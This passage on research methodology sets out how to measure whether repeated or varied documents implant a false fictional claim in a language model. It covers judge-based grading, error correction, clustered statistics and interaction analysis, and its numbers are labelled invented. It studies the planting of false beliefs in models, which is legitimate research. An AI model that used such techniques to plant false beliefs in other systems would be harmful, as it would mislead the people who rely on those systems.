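| Free response | "When did the Marrowby Bridge open?" | Whether the model would give the answer in another setting |
| Indirect question | "How old was the bridge in 1950?" | Claims that the model accepts but fails to apply |
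| Challenge | "Are you sure? Other sources disagree." | Whether the model gives way to any objection |
| Truth probe | The probe's score for "The bridge opened in 1938" | Whether the model would defend or use the claim |

Answer probabilities are the best main measure for the effects of repetition and form. They don't require a judge and can show a shift too small to change the model's reply. The other measures are more useful for studying belief.

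Researchers should also run every behavioural test on a model prompted to pretend that the claim is true. If this model scores as high on a test as a trained model does, researchers can't use that test to distinguish belief from role-play.

The experimenter should name the main measure before looking at any results. With five measures and 30 combinations, some comparison will probably look impressive by chance.

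### Grading the free responses

A judge model can label thousands of replies. Sutradhar and Roger showed their judge two descriptions, one of a world where the false claim is true and one of the real world, without saying which was which. The judge labelled each reply as fitting one description, fitting the other, or ambiguous. Its instructions, taken from Slocum and colleagues, were to label a reply ambiguous if it contained substantial elements of both.

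This rule causes trouble when documents disagree. "Sources give both 1931 and 1938" is the best possible answer to evenly balanced documents, but the judge would probably call it ambiguous, and Slocum's group discarded ambiguous replies. Discarding them can also hide a difference between conditions, as these invented results show:

| Condition | 1938 | 1931 | Ambiguous | Share for 1938, ambiguous replies dropped | Share for 1938, all replies |
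|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% | 45% |
| Varied | 54 | 36 | 10 | 60% | 54% |

Refusals raise a similar problem. On questions about later events, Slocum's trained models refused to answer 20 per cent of the time and the original model refused 50 per cent of the time. The published scores cover only the questions each model answered, so the two scores may rest on different questions. Reporting each kind of reply as a share of all replies, including refusals, avoids both problems. Replies that mention both years should have their own label.

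The judge should also score separately whether the reply names the document as its source. When Sutradhar and Roger presented a claim as a news article or a policy document instead of a single sentence, their Qwen3-8B model cited the prompt more often, and the share of replies that adopted the claim without citing the prompt fell from 0.77 to about 0.4. A researcher who counted only those replies could conclude that articles are much less persuasive than sentences, but part of the drop comes from the model naming its source more often.

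### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on a sample of replies that people have labelled by hand. The sample gives two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of replies that really support the claim and that the judge labels correctly. Specificity, q₀, is the share of the other replies that it labels correctly. If θ is the true rate, the judge will report

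p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and that the judge's measured rate for the verbatim condition is 0.62. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

The judge may grade one condition more accurately than another. Say its specificity is 0.95 for the varied condition, perhaps because those replies are clearer, and the true rate is again 0.60. The judge will report 0.56, so the conditions will seem to differ by 6 points when their true rates are the same. Applying the verbatim condition's correction to the varied replies widens the gap, because it turns 0.56 into 0.51. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify using one calibration for several models,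 and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison. The same applies to using one calibration for several conditions, so each condition needs its own hand-labelled replies.

The correction is uncertain. If a specificity of 0.80 is estimated from only 50 replies, its standard error is about 0.06, which alone gives the corrected rate of 0.60 a standard error of about 0.03.

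Correction can't help if the experimenter has tuned the model on the measure. An obvious way to do this is to reward the model for replies that the judge will count as belief. Choosing the best of several prompts, corpora or training checkpoints by belief rate is a milder form, and Slocum's group chose its system prompt in a similar way. A stricter approach is to make all such choices on a separate set of claims that is excluded from the final analysis.

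### How many observations are there?

Suppose the true belief rate is 0.60 in some condition. With one question for each of 24 independent claims, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 24) = 0.10

An approximate 95 per cent interval then runs from 0.40 to 0.80, which is too wide to be of much use. Asking 50 questions about each of the 24 claims does not necessarily narrow it. If a model that accepts a claim gives the matching answer to all 50 questions, and a model that rejects it never does, the 49 questions after the first add no information and the standard error is still 0.10. Treating the answers as 1,200 independent observations would incorrectly reduce it to 0.014.

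*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which cover this case, the case where answers are unrelated, and everything in between. For K claims with m questions each, where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same claim, the standard error is approximately

√( p(1 − p) / (Km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

Here are some results for a belief rate of 0.60, with invented values of ρ:

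| Claims | Questions per claim | ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 24 | 50 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.061 |
| 24 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.056 |
| 48 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.043 |

If answers to questions about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of claims makes the estimated effect much more precise, while asking five times as many questions about each claim hardly helps. Asking varied questions is still useful for showing whether a claim affects many kinds of answer.

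Answers could also resemble each other because they share a question type, a document order or a judge, so the claim isn't obviously the right unit for clustering. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatments. Here, the 24 claims represent all the claims that someone might inject, and each corpus is about a claim, not a question. Both are reasons to cluster by claim. In Schuster's data, the natural unit would be the fictional entity, because each appears in about 20 pairs of tables.

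The results of Bouleimen and colleagues show how much the unit of analysis can matter. In their main analysis, repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings by an estimated 0.98, with a standard error of about 0.03. That analysis allowed each statement its own starting level but assumed that repetition affected them all equally. In a second analysis with one data point per statement, the estimate was 0.87 and the standard error about 0.11. The two analyses don't measure exactly the same quantity, but much of the fourfold difference in standard error probably comes from treating ratings of the same 100 statements as separate evidence. They also ran the same prompt three times in each set-up, but the ratings were practically identical, so the extra runs added almost no information.

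Even clustered standard errors are unreliable with very few clusters. The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against these intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly. That advice applies to this experiment, which has 24 claims.

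The experimenter tests every claim in every combination and can therefore compare each claim with itself across conditions, an advantage these figures leave out. If some claims are easier to implant than others regardless of form, that variation makes each belief rate less certain but largely cancels out in the difference between two conditions.

### An interaction between repetition and framing

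Repetition may have a larger effect when the documents are varied. This would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Variation requires at least two documents, so the comparison starts there. The numbers below are invented. Each log-odds figure is an average over the 24 fictional claims, and the probability beside it is converted from that average.

| Form | Two documents | Eight documents | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
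|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 0.50 (log-odds 0.00) | 0.70 (0.85) | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| Varied | 0.80 (log-odds 1.39) | 0.95 (2.94) | +0.15 | +1.56 |

Log-odds are a better scale than probability for measuring the effect of repetition here, because the varied condition starts at a probability of 0.80, which leaves little room to rise. Going from two documents to eight multiplies the odds of 1938 by 2.3 when the documents are copies and by 4.75 when they are varied. Repetition therefore matters more for varied documents when measured in log-odds, even though the probability of 1938 rises less.

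A regression can estimate all of this at once:

log-odds = a + bR + cV + dRV + u + vR + w

R is 0 for two documents and 1 for eight, and V is 0 for verbatim and 1 for varied. In the example, a is 0, b is 0.85 (the effect of repeating copies), c is 1.39 (the effect of variety with two documents) and d is 0.71 (the interaction). The last three terms allow for differences the experiment isn't about. Each claim has its own starting level, u, and its own response to repetition, v, and each set of filler documents has its own effect, w. Bouleimen's main analysis included equivalents of u and w but not v.

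To judge whether an interaction of 0.71 could be due to chance, the experimenter can calculate the interaction separately for each of the 24 claims. Suppose these values have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is then 1.2 / √24, or 0.24. A 95 per cent interval extends about 2.07 standard errors either side of 0.71, from 0.20 to 1.22. That would be fairly good evidence of an interaction, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size precisely.

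This shortcut works for answer probabilities but not for free responses. If a model gives the claimed answer to all ten questions about one bridge, the log-odds for that bridge are infinite. The regression avoids this problem by fitting the individual replies for all the claims together.

The experiment allows many such comparisons, so the significance threshold needs to be adjusted for their number. Schuster and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method. With four planned comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

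### What each result would support

The varied documents may not be independent, but a small additional test can separate the effect of variety from that of independence. In one version, eight varied documents all credit the same leaflet. In the other, each document reports a separate observation; one might be a diary entry from opening day and another an engineer's invoice. Both versions have the same number of documents, the same lengths and the same mix of genres.

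A second additional test adds source names, which the main experiment leaves out. The supporting documents first carry the name of a government agency and the opposing documents carry the name of a social media account, and then the names are swapped.

More than one explanation may be partly right. In the invented results above, copies had an effect, which counting evidence alone would not predict. Varied documents had a larger effect than copies, so copying alone doesn't explain the results either. The pattern may also differ between documents in the prompt and documents in the training data, so the table needs to be interpreted separately for each.

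| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: the year that appears more often becomes more likely | Eight copies shift the log-odds as far as eight varied documents do, and are level with eight varied opponents | Copies after the first have no effect |
| Evidence counting: each independent report adds to the log-odds | Separate observations add up, while copies and documents that credit one leaflet add almost nothing | Documents that credit one leaflet work as well as separate observations |
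| Source trust: the answer follows the more credible source | Swapping the names reverses the answer, even when the trusted source has fewer documents | Swapping the names makes little difference |
| Plausibility: the model's earlier knowledge sets how much support a claim needs | Less plausible claims need more documents in every form, and invented claims need the fewest | Claims at all four levels need about the same number |
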